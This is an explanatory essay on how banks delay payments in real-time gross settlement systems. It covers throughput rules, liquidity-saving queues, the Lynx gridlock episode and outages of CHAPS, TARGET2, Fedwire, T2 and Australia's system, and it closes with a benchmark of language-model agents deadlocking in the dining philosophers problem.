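An empty result can also be misleading. If each bank again has 10 but C keeps its payment of 25 to A in its own system, the central queue contains only A's 15 and B's 20. A is short by 5, so the operator removes the 15. B is then short by 10, so the operator removes the 20. The result is empty, as in the deadlock, even though the banks have enough money to settle all three payments together. For this reason, the Bank of England bars CHAPS members from queuing payments in their own systems except in emergencies.

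## Which rules get banks to pay sooner, and how do banks respond?

Banning internal queues has limited effect because the operator cannot see every payment a bank is holding back. Operators therefore also use credit, deadlines, prices and limits to change banks' incentive to delay, but banks do not always respond as intended.

### Free credit and priced credit

In the two-bank game, banks that can borrow for free during the day have no reason to wait, but the central bank then bears the risk that one of them fails. According to *A tale of the water-supplying plumber*, a survey of research on this kind of lending, cheap credit also leads banks to borrow more than they should.

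Until April 1994, the Federal Reserve let banks overdraw their accounts during the day for free, up to a cap. It then began charging a fee. Hancock and Wilcox (1996), in *Intraday Management of Bank Reserves*, found that the caps alone did little to reduce total overdrafts. They estimate that the fee cut the average daily peak in overdrafts on Fedwire by about $93 billion.

The Federal Reserve's fee on daylight overdrafts was small. According to American Banker's *Daylight overdrafts slashed by new fees, Fed aide says*, the Fed added up a bank's overdraft at every minute of the day and divided the total by 600 minutes. It then subtracted 10% of the bank's risk-based capital and charged interest on the rest, initially at 0.1% a year. A bank with $5 billion of capital that was overdrawn by $3 billion for 200 minutes would have had an average overdraft of $1 billion. After the $500 million deduction,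 it would have owed about $1,400 for the day on the remaining $500 million.

A fee may also slow payments, as in the two-bank game. Alexandrova Kabadjova and colleagues found that payments settled later when reserves became more expensive to hold. They also found that payments settled later where the collateral for central bank credit cost less, the opposite of what they had expected.

Banks may also avoid credit that is free. Duffie (2026), in *The Payment System Puts a Floor on the Fed's Balance Sheet*, reports that the ten largest American banks together overdrew their accounts by an average of $120 billion a day in the first half of 2007, when the Federal Reserve still charged a fee. It now normally lends against collateral without a fee, yet the daily peak in overdrafts for all banks has averaged less than $5 billion since 2020.

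Banks hold far more reserves than they did in 2007, which explains part of the fall in overdrafts. But the ten largest banks made little use of overdrafts even in September 2019, when reserves were short and payments were late. Duffie attributes this to rules introduced after the 2008 crisis, which require large banks to show that they can meet their liquidity needs from their own resources. If a bank overdraws its account, its supervisors may conclude that it can't meet those needs itself.

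### Deadlines and tariffs

Under priced credit, paying early makes sense for a bank only if it expects others to do the same. A throughput rule, which requires each bank to send a set share of its daily payments by set times, gives it reason to expect this. In 2014, CHAPS still required half of each bank's payments by noon, and its afternoon deadline had become 85% by 3 p.m., again averaged over a month. Canada's large-value system, Lynx, has targets of 25% by 10 a.m., 60% by 1 p.m. and 80% by 4:30 p.m. Its operator monitors whether banks meet these targets, but they are not a formal rule. Fedwire has neither rules nor targets of this kind.

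Alexandrova Kabadjova and colleagues found that where banks had incentives to pay early, they settled earlier and their payments coincided more closely. They also needed less liquidity for the same payments and shared the burden of providing it more evenly. These are correlations across a few countries and concern early-payment incentives in general, so they do not isolate the effect of throughput rules.

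CHAPS banks reuse the money they receive far more than Fedwire banks do. Fedwire banks settle only about $4 of payments per dollar of liquidity, but throughput rules are not the only difference between the two systems. *Recycling is good for the liquidity environment* (2016), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, lists three possible reasons for the high reuse in CHAPS: the throughput rules, the central queue, and the tiered membership, in which smaller banks pay through a few direct members.

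A deadline can force a bank to use its own money when its receipts are late. It is also hard to meet for a bank whose customers order most of their payments in the afternoon, so CHAPS members could apply for a waiver. Monthly averaging gives banks some flexibility, but it weakens the rule on the days that matter most. In a month of 20 equally busy days, a bank could send nothing before noon on one day and still comply by sending about 53% by noon on the other 19.

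Operators can also charge more for late payments. In Switzerland's RTGS system, banks pay a lower fee for payments made early in the day than for those made near the close. The extra charge has to be large enough to rival what a bank saves on liquidity by waiting. Fedwire's surcharge for payments after 5 p.m. is 26 cents a message, whereas Bech estimated that tying up collateral for a $100 million payment costs at least $330 a day. A flat charge per message may bring small payments forward, but it has almost no effect on the large ones that use most of the liquidity.

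Norwegian banks agreed among themselves to send most of their payments around 1 p.m. Some of these payments could have gone earlier, but sending them at the same time saves liquidity because banks receive money as they pay it out. An operator that wants banks to need less liquidity may therefore choose a different schedule from one that wants payments finished early in case something breaks down.

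### Limits on what one bank sends another

A bilateral limit lets a bank submit payments that it might otherwise hold back for fear that the recipient will keep the money. If A sets a limit of £50 million on B, A's payments to B stop once it has sent £50 million more than it has received from B, and start again when B pays. *How has the Liquidity Saving Mechanism reduced banks' intraday liquidity costs* (Davey and Gray, 2014) describes such limits in the CHAPS queue, and a second limit on what a bank sends to all the others combined. Limits like these could have automatically stopped banks from sending so much money to the Bank of New York in 2001.

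In the main payment stream of Canada's previous system, which ran from 1999 to 2021, each bank set a limit on how much each other bank could owe it. The operator capped what a bank could owe overall at a fixed percentage of the total limits the others had granted it. At 30%, for example, a bank granted limits of 50 and 70 by two others could owe at most 36. Each bank pledged collateral equal to the same percentage of the largest limit it had granted. The system let banks pay before they had the money. If one failed, the surviving banks' collateral helped cover its debts, and the Bank of Canada guaranteed any remaining loss.

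Tight limits can themselves block payments. Suppose A owes B 30 and B owes A 20. Settling the two payments together would leave A a net 10 down. If A's limit on B is 5, neither payment settles through the queue, even though both banks have plenty of money. Davey and Gray do not estimate how much the limits contributed to liquidity savings or payment speed in CHAPS.

### Plentiful reserves

Central banks can also supply banks with so much money that they have little reason to delay payments. American banks held less than $10 billion in reserves at the Federal Reserve in early 2007 and hold about $3 trillion now. In December 2025 the Federal Reserve began buying about $40 billion of government bills a month to keep reserves growing with the needs of the payment system.

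Duffie reports evidence that holding more reserves leads banks to pay sooner. He and his colleagues studied payments to the ten banks most active in lending against government bonds. For each additional $100 billion in reserves that the next 90 largest banks held in the morning, the time by which half of their payments to these ten banks had arrived was about 11 minutes earlier. Reserves explained about a third of the variation in timing.

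The longest delay in more than ten years of data came on 17 September 2019, when total reserves had fallen to about $1.4 trillion. That was over a hundred times the early 2007 level, but still too little for banks that no longer wanted to overdraw their accounts. As payments slowed, banks became reluctant to lend, and the interest rate on overnight loans secured by government bonds jumped to 3.15 percentage points above the rate the Federal Reserve pays on reserves. Interest rates had given little warning. Duffie suggests that banks came to expect delays from one another and acted on that expectation, as in the bad equilibrium of the stag hunt.

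Since officials cannot tell where this point lies, they keep a margin above it. The central bank then pays more interest to banks and has a larger balance sheet, which is politically contentious. Banks may also come to depend on large reserves, because they stop maintaining the staff and systems needed to manage with less.

Banks may hold much of their Federal Reserve balances for purposes other than payments. JPMorgan Chase cut its balance from $409 billion at the end of 2023 to $63 billion by the third quarter of 2025 and put much of the difference into government debt. Duffie concludes that the bank had been holding a large part of that balance as an investment.

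Norway gives banks a reason to lend out reserves they do not need. Since October 2011, its central bank has paid its main policy rate on each bank's reserves only up to a quota, and one percentage point less on anything above it. Overnight lending between banks rose sharply after the change. New Zealand introduced a similar system in 2007 and reduced total reserves without unsettling overnight interest rates.

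### A queue that pays when others pay

A central queue, or liquidity-saving mechanism, also changes when banks choose to pay. *An Economic Analysis of Liquidity-Saving Mechanisms* (Martin and McAndrews, 2008) compares banks in an ordinary RTGS system to two overly polite men who each insist that the other go through the door first. Those banks can only pay now or later, whereas a queue also lets a bank tell the system to pay as soon as the other bank does.

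In the two-bank game with collateralised credit, both banks waited and each bore a cost of 4. If each can instead submit its payment in the morning on condition that the other's arrives, the two payments settle together, neither bank borrows, and the cost is zero. A bank could set the same condition in its own internal queue, but that would not determine which bank pays first, because each would hold its payment until the other's arrived.

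Martin and McAndrews model a large number of banks that each have one payment to send, in the morning or the afternoon. Some payments are urgent, and a bank loses nothing by delaying the rest. Each bank also makes and receives a payment that it cannot postpone, through an institution such as the one that settles currency trades. Depending on when these two payments occur, the bank has extra cash in the morning, a shortfall, or neither. A bank whose account is below zero at the end of the morning pays to borrow.

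A queue can help even when no payments offset each other. A bank may submit a payment earlier because it knows the payment will not leave until money has come in, which insures the bank against having to borrow.

But banks that would have paid at once may also want this insurance, and that can make the group worse off, as a simple example separate from Martin and McAndrews's model shows. Each of five banks in a line owes $1 to the next, and the last owes $1 to a bank outside the line. The first is waiting for $1 from another outside bank, which has a one in five chance of paying late. Borrowing $1 costs 3, and delaying a payment costs 1.

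Without a queue, the first bank does best to pay in the morning. Its expected cost is 0.6, from a one-in-five chance of paying 3 to borrow, whereas waiting until the afternoon costs it 1 for certain. The other four banks pass the dollar along without borrowing, so the group's total expected cost is also 0.6. With a queue, the first bank can make its payment depend on receiving the money it is owed. This cuts its expected cost to 0.2, from a one-in-five chance of a delay that costs 1. The other four now face the same risk and do best to queue as well. All five payments then wait if the outside bank is late, which raises the group's total expected cost to 1.

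The first bank had been providing the money that started the line of payments, and the queue gave it a cheaper option. In their more technical paper, *Liquidity-saving mechanisms* (2008), Martin and McAndrews conclude that a queue can raise or lower welfare, depending on the costs and on how many banks face each kind of pressure. Queues usually get more payments settled early, but not always.

The release condition also matters. A "balance-reactive" queue releases a payment when the bank's balance exceeds a level the bank has chosen, while a "receipt-reactive" queue releases it only against money the bank has recently received. *A Study of Competing Designs for a Liquidity-Saving Mechanism* (Martin and McAndrews, 2008) finds that neither design is better in every case. Urgent payments settle at least as early with the receipt-reactive design, but payments that are free to delay always wait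 under it, whereas some settle early in a balance-reactive queue.

### What CHAPS banks saved

In April 2013, the Bank of England added a queue to CHAPS because a safety rule had given banks a new reason to delay payments. Before 2009, a bank could count the same liquid assets as its emergency buffer and as money for the day's payments. The regulator then required enough for both purposes, so a bank that used more liquidity in CHAPS had to hold more liquid assets. The Bank of England expected banks to respond by waiting for incoming payments before sending their own, and the queue gave them another way to save liquidity.

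Banks submitted their payments much earlier. The share of the day's value that reached the system by 8 a.m. rose from about 8% to 24%. Queued payments waited seven and a half minutes on average, and the time by which half of the day's value had settled barely changed, from 12:11 to 12:00. Most of the earlier submission therefore just gave the algorithm more payments to match.

Before the change, the banks together needed an average of £21.2 billion of their own liquidity a day. Davey and Gray used the pattern of earlier payments to estimate what the banks would have needed without the queue. For July to November 2013, the estimate was again about £21.2 billion, while actual use averaged £16.9 billion, a saving of 20%. For the following four months, the estimate was £22.5 billion and actual use averaged £18.7 billion, a saving of about 17%.

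Simulations had suggested that savings of 30% were possible. Davey and Gray think the simulations may have misjudged how banks would manage their queues. CHAPS had also gained members, which probably left proportionately fewer payments to offset. Bank Underground's *Saving Liquidity in a Liquidity-abundant World* (2016) adds that the payments that need the most liquidity often have fixed times, so banks cannot reschedule them to coincide with offsetting payments.

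The British estimate depends on a before-and-after comparison, with no similar unchanged system as a control. The international evidence is weaker. Alexandrova Kabadjova and colleagues found no statistical link between having a liquidity-saving mechanism and using less liquidity for the same payments. Much of their data comes from years when reserves were ample and banks had little reason to use a queue. The researchers also suspect that banks adapt to particular features of these mechanisms. For example, banks coordinated their payments less where the queue could let payments overtake one another, and this may have cancelled some of the benefit.

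Duffie suggests that the Federal Reserve consider a queue for Fedwire, at least for payments among the largest banks. He does not predict how much it would save. Savings in other payment systems are a poor guide because five banks send about half of Fedwire's payments by value and the system has an unusual structure. Building and testing the queue would probably take years.

### How Canadian banks learned to create gridlock

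Canada opened its Lynx payment system on 30 August 2021. *How Banks Create Gridlock to Save Liquidity* (Garratt, Lu and Tian, 2023) follows its first month using detailed payment records. Lynx has two streams, and banks keep a separate balance in each. Payments in the urgent stream settle one at a time. The main stream also settles payments one at a time when the bank's balance covers them, and it queues the rest. Queued payments wait for incoming money, smaller ones can overtake larger ones, and an algorithm periodically searches for payments that can settle together.

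A payment enters this queue only if the bank has too little money in the main stream, and banks cannot choose to put it there. When Lynx opened, banks had far more money there than they needed. The Bank of Canada's purchases of government bonds had left banks with large balances, which it paid into the main stream every morning. Although 96% of payments by value went through the main stream on the first day, the system rarely had gridlock to resolve.

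A bank that wanted its payments queued had to move money out of the main stream. Garratt and colleagues describe this choice as a "gridlock game". In the simplest version, two banks, A and B, owe each other $1. Keeping the dollar in the main stream costs a bank *L*. Moving it out costs *M* in staff time and effort. If both banks move their dollars out, each also bears a small cost *Q* while the algorithm settles their payments together. The table lists A's cost, then B's, for *L* = 3, *M* = 1 and *Q* = 0.5.

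| | B keeps money in the stream | B moves it out |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps money in the stream | *L*, *L* (3, 3) | *L*, *M* (3, 1) |
| A moves it out | *M*, *L* (1, 3) | *M* + *Q*, *M* + *Q* (1.5, 1.5) |

As long as *M* + *Q* is less than *L*, moving the money out is cheaper for each bank whatever the other does. Both end with a cost of 1.5 instead of 3, because the algorithm settles their payments without the money they removed, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each bank's attempt to save left both worse off.

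With more banks, moving money out becomes worthwhile even if it takes more effort, because one transfer affects payments to every other bank. If 16 banks each owe $1 to every other bank, all of them leaving the stream empty is an equilibrium as long as *M* is below 37.5, with *L* and *Q* as before. If some banks still find the effort too great and keep their money in the stream, the others have even more reason to remove theirs, because they can use the money those banks send.

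On the first day, one bank took a large sum out of the main stream at about 11 a.m., and its payments began to queue soon after. At around 4 p.m. and 5 p.m. it put money back to release them. Other banks tried similar moves over the next two weeks. Payments Canada, which runs the system, held daily support sessions where it showed banks how much money was sitting in the stream and how little they were using the queue. Participants also discussed the advantages of holding less. On 16 September most of them cut their balances at once.

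The table compares daily averages before the change with those for the seven working days from 16 to 24 September, in Canadian dollars.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Money in the main stream | $88.2 billion | $12.8 billion |
| Share of payment value that queued | 14.3% | 32.1% |
| Value settled by the algorithm | $1.3 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Average settlement time, weighted by value | about 12:00 | about 12:20 |
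| Liquidity used | $24.9 billion | $21.9 billion |
| Payments settled per dollar of liquidity used | $7.48 | $8.63 |

Most of the fall in the table's first row was money that had been idle. Garratt and colleagues also give the fall as 76%, less than the table implies, and describe it as a reduction in the system's liquidity. The liquidity banks used, measured by how far each bank's payments ran ahead of its receipts during the day, fell by only 12%, which was not statistically significant. Payments per dollar used rose by about 15%, a statistically significant change.

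The algorithm settled only about 8% of the value that queued after the change. Most of the rest left the queue when money arrived from another bank or the sender added funds. Most of the queueing was therefore waiting for receipts, which banks have always done, but the payments now waited in a queue that the algorithm could search.

Garratt and colleagues conclude that banks want direct control over which payments wait in the queue. They recommend a voluntary queue, in which a bank could mark a payment to wait even if it had the money. Staff would then not have to move funds between streams all day, and banks might submit more of the payments they now hold in their own systems. A later version of their paper, *How Banks Create Gridlock in Payment Systems to Save Liquidity*, appeared in the *Journal of Money, Credit and Banking*.

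### Abuse or efficient use?

Lynx's designers meant gridlock resolution for banks that ran short of money. Banks with plenty of money trigger it by making themselves look short in one stream. This is arguably abuse, because the banks save liquidity while their customers wait longer for their money, and any bank that keeps funding the stream supplies some of the liquidity that the others save. The longer queue also leaves more payments waiting if a bank's computers fail, and may make it harder for an operator to notice a bank that really is in trouble.

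The delay also affected whether Lynx met its target of settling 60% of the day's value by 1 p.m. The averages that Garratt and colleagues report imply that the system reached 60% by about 12:55 p.m. before the change and by about 1:45 p.m. after it.

On the other hand, the banks acted openly, and the operator had pointed out the unused queue to them. Their money was still in Lynx, and they could move it back within the day, as the bank in the first-day example did. The average time a payment spent in the queue did not increase significantly. Smaller balances may also make the system safer in one respect, because many banks send payments automatically, and a bank with a very large balance could pay out a lot before it noticed that another bank had stopped paying.

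"Efficient use" seems the better description, because the banks were doing by hand what CHAPS members can do by marking a payment as non-urgent. But the measured saving is modest and comes from only a few days. A voluntary queue would make the same saving easier, but banks could also use it for payments they would otherwise have sent at once, as in Martin and McAndrews's model. Payments settled no later than before in CHAPS, which combined its queue with binding throughput rules, but they settled later in Lynx, where the operator only monitored its targets.

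## What happens when the central payment system itself fails?

The queue that CHAPS adopted in 2013 reduced the liquidity banks needed, but it also made the software more complicated, which helped cause an outage of about nine hours on 20 October 2014. If a single bank breaks down, the others can stop paying it and keep paying each other, but if the central system breaks down, no bank can pay through it, however much money the bank holds.

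Operators keep a copy of the system at a second site, and some also have a separate, simpler emergency system. In several large outages, the switch to a backup (called "failover") happened late or not at all.

### CHAPS in 2014: a switch that looked riskier than the repair

Deloitte's *Independent Review of RTGS Outage on 20 October 2014* (2015), commissioned by the Bank of England, gives the fullest account. Over the weekend before the outage, Bank staff had replaced one CHAPS member with its subsidiary. They had not removed a member since 2008. In the meantime, the Bank had added the queue and an emergency system called MIRS, and this work had left three undetected faults in the main system.

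Staff tested the change by having every existing member exchange £1 with the new member, but they didn't test payments between existing members. At 6:02 a.m. on Monday, one existing member tried to pay another, and settlement stopped. Urgent payments then unexpectedly began settling again, so staff no longer knew whether the accounts were correct. The Bank's second site replicated the first, so switching to it would not have avoided the faulty software.

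MIRS was a separate system, but it took up to two and a half hours to start. It had no liquidity-saving queue and ran at only one data centre, and staff feared making errors if they tried to move back to the main system before the weekend. When Jon Cunliffe, a deputy governor, asked about MIRS at around 8:30 a.m., staff expected to finish the repair by about 11:30, roughly when MIRS could have been ready. They later expected to restart the main system at 12:30, then at 2:15 p.m., and with each estimate the repair seemed close enough to make switching pointless.

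Most of the delay came from checking the accounts. Staff had no prepared method and had to write seven database queries that day, so the check took 165 minutes instead of the 60 to 90 they expected. The accounts were in order. At 2:10 p.m. staff released 157 stuck payments, which settled in three seconds. They then turned off the queue and readmitted the banks in stages over 25 minutes. They also asked banks to raise their limits on payments to one another, so the usual limits would not hold up the backlog. By 8 p.m. the system had settled all 142,759 of the day's payments, worth £289.3 billion.

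Deloitte concluded that repairing the system was the right decision, but that switching early to MIRS, the backup system, could have helped the public. MIRS could process a peak day's payments in two and a half hours, so even allowing for its start-up time, staff could wait until about 3 p.m. to switch and still finish by 8 p.m. But house purchases normally complete by 1 p.m., so helping buyers required an earlier switch. The governor had asked that morning about times when payments bunch together, and staff did not mention house purchases.

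In a Law Society survey with 157 responses, 30% said the purchase completed the next day or later. Deloitte used this to estimate that about 700 sales may have been late. Land Registry records show about 750 fewer sales than on a typical Monday, which fits the estimate, although banks also reported a quiet day for housing.

In its response, *Independent review of RTGS outage on 20 October 2014* (2015), the Bank of England accepted all the recommendations. It postponed non-routine changes to the system, put a deputy governor in charge of the board overseeing the system's strategy, and prepared scripts for future recoveries. It also began assessing whether it could return from MIRS to the main system during the week.

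### TARGET2 in 2020: a fault that reached both sites

TARGET2, the euro area's central payment system at the time, had four sites, two in each of two regions. On Friday 23 October 2020, engineers preparing for weekend work on its network added a setting that had already worked on six of eight devices. On the other two, it triggered a software defect that the manufacturer's support staff had known about since May but had not included in the manuals. The network became unstable at both sites in the active region.

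The news site BTW Media gives a timeline based on a second Deloitte review and European Central Bank (ECB) documents. Payments stopped at about 2:40 p.m. Operators tried to recover within the region, but the second site depended on the same network. A contingency module for critical payments was also unavailable. The operators did not decide to move TARGET2 to the Italian region until about 8:30 p.m., although the rules for such systems call for a design that can resume within two hours.

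The move took another two hours. Even then, some payment messages could not get through until staff restarted servers by hand. Full service returned at about 1:20 a.m., and the operators kept the business day open until 3:30 a.m. to clear the queues. The ECB (2020) put the outage at almost ten hours.

In August, operators had successfully switched to a second site in the same region, which was technically available about an hour after they began the move. This showed that the backup could handle one kind of fault, but not that it could handle a network fault affecting both sites.

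About 85% of the day's payments by value had already settled when TARGET2 failed. The system still rejected more than 900 transactions, worth about €12 billion, and some banks could not resend payments because their own systems had closed. Missing files also delayed transfers to the public. Banks could not move money into overnight deposits at the central bank, so those deposits were some €400 billion lower than usual, though the banks still held the money elsewhere.

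The review covered five incidents in 2020 and made 18 recommendations. The ECB (2021) lists recovery testing and crisis communication among the weaknesses. Operators had no proper environment for testing network changes and no clear deadline for deciding to switch regions. The central banks that ran TARGET2 drew up 155 remedial actions and had completed all but one by July 2025.

### Fedwire in 2021 and T2 in 2025

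On 24 February 2021, an automated maintenance process that the Federal Reserve normally ran after hours started during the business day and disrupted all 14 of its payment and related services. A spokeswoman called it "human error" (Banking Dive, 2021). Having several services therefore gave little protection against a shared fault.

The Federal Reserve noticed the problem with Fedwire at 11:15 a.m. The Associated Press (2021) reported that the system was down from about 12:40 to 3:15 p.m. FXStreet's *Federal Reserve resolves central bank applications* (2021) reported that staff restarted it the same afternoon and that the Federal Reserve planned to extend deadlines. The Federal Reserve also said it had taken steps to make Fedwire more resilient. These brief statements do not explain why no backup took over, so this outage is weaker evidence about failover than the two outages Deloitte investigated.

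T2, the European payment system that succeeded TARGET2, failed on 27 February 2025 because of a defective hardware component, according to *The treatment of settlement fails with respect to the CSDR penalty mechanism* (2025), a statement by ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator. Problems began at 8:07 a.m., and T2 was down from 10:15 a.m. until 6 p.m.

Technicians first suspected the database, according to Business Day's *ECB's multi-trillion payments breakdown raises concerns in Europe* (2025). Reuters' *New doubts over digital-euro plan after ECB outage* (2025) attributes part of the delay to this wrong diagnosis. The remedy depends on the cause. If the data are corrupt, the backup may contain the same errors, so operators have good reason to investigate before they switch to it. If hardware has failed, switching to a site with working hardware should help.

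The component had several backups of its own, but they did not start. An ECB official quoted in TimesLIVE's *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025) said the bank was still analysing why. An automatic switch may find it harder to detect a failure when a part slows down before it stops than when it fails outright, but the ECB had not confirmed at that point that this was the reason.

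A critic writing for Finextra argues that the two nearest sites were not exactly synchronised. If so, switching to the backup could also have been risky, because its records might have been missing a payment that settled just before the failure.

This time the contingency service was usable, which BTW Media counts among the improvements since 2020. The ECB also postponed the day's deadlines by several hours. The outage still delayed wages and welfare payments for thousands of people, according to The Paypers' *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week*. Afterwards the ECB promised measures to identify causes sooner. T2 had two more, shorter outages on 29 June and 6 July 2026. An ECB spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *Europe's Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week* attributed both to a recent software update.

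### A recovery that caused a second failure

Restoring service can cause new problems because the backlog arrives all at once. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Payments Settlements Outage* (2026) describes this happening on 27 January 2026. A digital certificate, which computers use to verify one another's identity, had expired. The bank had obtained a replacement in May 2025 but had not installed it. From 9:49 a.m., the system that passed on files for retail payments and property sales could not connect to its database.

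Staff identified the likely cause by 11:30 and tested a repair by 2:13 p.m. To install it, they had to halt the settlement of large payments for 25 minutes, even though it had been working. Retail files began moving again at 4:38 p.m. and property settlement at 5:17 p.m.

The backlog then slowed the file system, and staff restarted it. Under the heavy load, a check for duplicates missed 126 property transactions that had arrived twice. The database rejected the second copies, which protected the accounts, but the error blocked every property settlement behind them. Processing stopped at 7:32 p.m. The bank's alarms did not detect the stoppage, and staff learned of it an hour later from the company that administers the property batches. Bank staff corrected the 126 entries by hand, and settlement fully resumed at 10:24 p.m. The 526 batches still unsettled at closing time went through over the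 following days.

The Reserve Bank plans to review how it manages certificates, test the duplicate check under load and improve its alarms. It will also consider granting one long extension of hours instead of several short ones, because the repeated extensions that day left some banks unsure how long to keep working.

### What limits the damage

Extended hours help only if the restored system can work faster than usual. CHAPS could settle a full day's payments in under three hours, so a mid-afternoon restart after its outage was early enough. The banks and their customers also have to stay open. Some house buyers' money still arrived too late for them to complete their purchases that day.

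Operators can process a few critical payments by hand. In 2014, CHAPS members used fax to send the remaining payments owed to CLS, the system that settles currency trades. They finished by 9:51 a.m., too late to avoid delays in South Korea and Australia. When CHAPS restarted, CLS received 22 duplicates, and staff had to work out whether banks had sent the money twice or only repeated the instructions. Manual payments therefore need a record that staff can reconcile with the main system later.

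Final settlement makes that reconciliation easier. Once the Bank of England had confirmed its accounts, it knew which payments had settled and could release the rest without reversing any. Australian banks had a harder time with retail files exchanged through the Reserve Bank, because its help desk could not tell what had happened to some of the files. Some banks spent more than two days comparing records and resending files.

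### One stronger system or several?

The case for strengthening a single system is that most of these failures had ordinary causes. Better testing might have caught the faults in CHAPS and TARGET2, and a reminder that someone acted on would have prevented the Australian outage. But past reliability is a poor guide to future reliability. CHAPS had no downtime in the five years before it failed. Its availability target of 99.95% allows about seven minutes of downtime a month, so a nine-hour outage equals more than six years of permitted downtime.

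A payment system can still fail after it has been strengthened, as T2 did soon after the ECB completed its overhaul. Central Banking's *Number of unplanned outages in RTGS systems doubles* reports an average of 2.2 unplanned outages among 38 central banks in its 2026 survey, up from an average of one among 40 a year earlier. The two surveys may not cover the same banks, so the increase could partly reflect which banks responded.

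A second system helps only if it does not share the fault. Juni's *Incident in TIPS affecting EUR & SEK payments* (2025) relayed a notice that TIPS, Europe's instant-payment system, also had trouble during the T2 outage. Australia's equivalent kept working in January 2026, but staff renewed certificates on its database that evening as a precaution. Adding a backup can also introduce faults, as adding MIRS did to CHAPS.

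A backup may not need every feature of the main system. The ECB's report on TARGET2 in 2020 describes simulations that removed the algorithms for offsetting and reordering payments. In most years from 2014 to 2019, this left only an extra 0.18% to 0.57% of the day's value unsettled. Banks had very large balances then, so more would probably go unsettled if liquidity were scarce.

Unlike an emergency system that stays idle until needed, two systems running side by side tie up liquidity in normal times, because money in one cannot settle payments in the other. In the first section's example of three banks, A owes B 15, B owes C 20, and C owes A 25. Suppose A's payment goes through one system and the other two go through a second, and each system can settle its own payments jointly. The table shows how much money each bank must supply.

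| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Two systems, with transfers between them | 15 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Two systems, without transfers | 15 | 20 | 5 | 40 |

If B can transfer money between the systems, it can put the 15 it receives from A toward the 20 it needs in the second system. Otherwise, it has to find the full 20. An outage can cut off these transfers. In October 2020, the European system for settling securities stayed open, but banks could not move money between it and TARGET2.

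If payments are random, the cost is similar but smaller. When a bank divides its payments evenly between two systems, the typical swing in its balance in each is √½, or 71%, of the swing in a single system. It therefore needs about 41% more money in total, unless it can move money between the two during the day.

The outages suggest that one strong main system with a simple emergency system is better than several full systems side by side. The emergency system should be built differently from the main one and used regularly. It should also be able to take over critical payments early, while staff are still repairing the main system, an approach Deloitte recommended for CHAPS under the name "switch and fix". Where banks hold ample reserves, they could also split their money between two full systems. Where they rely heavily on money they receive from one another, as in CHAPS, splitting it would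 make gridlock more likely on ordinary days.

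## Do AI agents block one another when each waits for the rest?

In experiments, groups of AI agents often block one another even when they share a goal and, unlike banks, save nothing by waiting. The cost of liquidity therefore cannot explain all of these failures. The most direct test uses an old computer science exercise designed to illustrate circular waits.

### Five philosophers and five forks

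Five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork, each then waits for a fork a neighbour is holding.

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had copies of a language model play the philosophers. At each step, an agent can take its left fork, take its right fork, release what it holds, or wait. An agent with both forks eats and puts them down automatically. Each agent sees only its own two forks and its own meals, and a run lasts up to 30 steps. The instructions warned the agents about the circular wait and asked them to maximise the group's meals.

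A run counts as blocked if, at the end of any step, every fork is in use and no agent has two, even though an agent could still release its fork at the next step. Runs that reach the time limit without progress also count as blocked.

| | Blocked, acting at once | Meals per step, acting at once | Blocked, acting in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.446 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0.455 | 12 of 20 (60%) |
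| Grok 4.1 | 14 of 20 (70%) | 0.437 | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23 of 30 (77%) | 0.271 | 0 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 of 30 (90%) | 0.146 | 0 of 30 |
| Random moves | 4 of 30 (13%) | 0.303 | 0 of 30 |

All five models blocked more often than random play when they acted at the same time, but the samples are small, and the gap between GPT-5.2 and random play could be due to chance. GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok produced nearly 50% more meals than random play, so random play outperformed them only at avoiding blockages.

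Random play has an advantage here because it makes the agents less likely to all do the same thing. If all five grab a fork at once and each tosses a coin to choose the side, they block only if all go left or all go right, a chance of 1 in 16. If the same reasoning leads all five to the left fork, they always block. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) explains that identical agents with identical views need a source of randomness to choose different actions reliably, unless something else distinguishes them.

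Acting in turn solved the problem for most models because each agent could see what the previous one had done. Claude and Grok still stalled. In its blocked runs, Claude waited in about 36% of its moves, compared with 11% for Gemini. Its agents spent most of their other moves reaching for forks they could not get, and none of them ever held two forks or put one down. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute the stalling to a tendency to wait by default.

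Gemini agents never blocked one another when they acted in turn, but together they ate only about 1.7 meals in a 30-step run. A group can therefore avoid blockage, as this test defines it, and still get very little done.

### What got the philosophers eating

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed one condition at a time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had blocked most often. The agents still acted simultaneously.

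| Change | Blocked | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.146 |
| No stated goal | 100% | 0 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% | 0.146 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90% | 0.272 |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.532 |
| Advice to predict what neighbours will do | 5% | 0.585 |
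| Advice to wait a turn or two sometimes | 0% | 0.275 |
| A fixed grabbing order | 0% | 0.733 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% | 1.111 |

The fixed order worked best for five agents. Even-numbered philosophers take their right fork first and odd-numbered ones their left, so some neighbours reach for the same fork first. The one that misses it waits without holding a fork, so the agents cannot end up in a circle where each holds a fork that the next one needs. Every run under this rule produced 22 meals, though the agents shared them unevenly.

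One round of messages barely helped Gemini, and Llama blocked slightly more often with it than without. This is probably because agents that read each other's plans and then act at once can all change their minds in the same way. With more rounds, they can settle on different roles before any of them acts. After three rounds, the agents kept to their announced plans about 76% of the time. However, three rounds took four to five times as many calls to the model.

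Larger groups of agents did better, whereas larger payment systems had longer delays in Galbiati and Soramäki's simulations. A blockage requires every philosopher to hold exactly one fork, which is less likely with more philosophers. If five agents have a 7.4% chance of blocking at each step, they have a 90% chance of blocking within 30 steps. If they choose independently, doubling their number squares the risk per step, to about 0.55%, and lowers the 30-step risk to 15%, close to the 10% observed. The count of blockages would miss a jam at only one part of a larger table, but meals per agent also nearly quadrupled, so the improvement was real.

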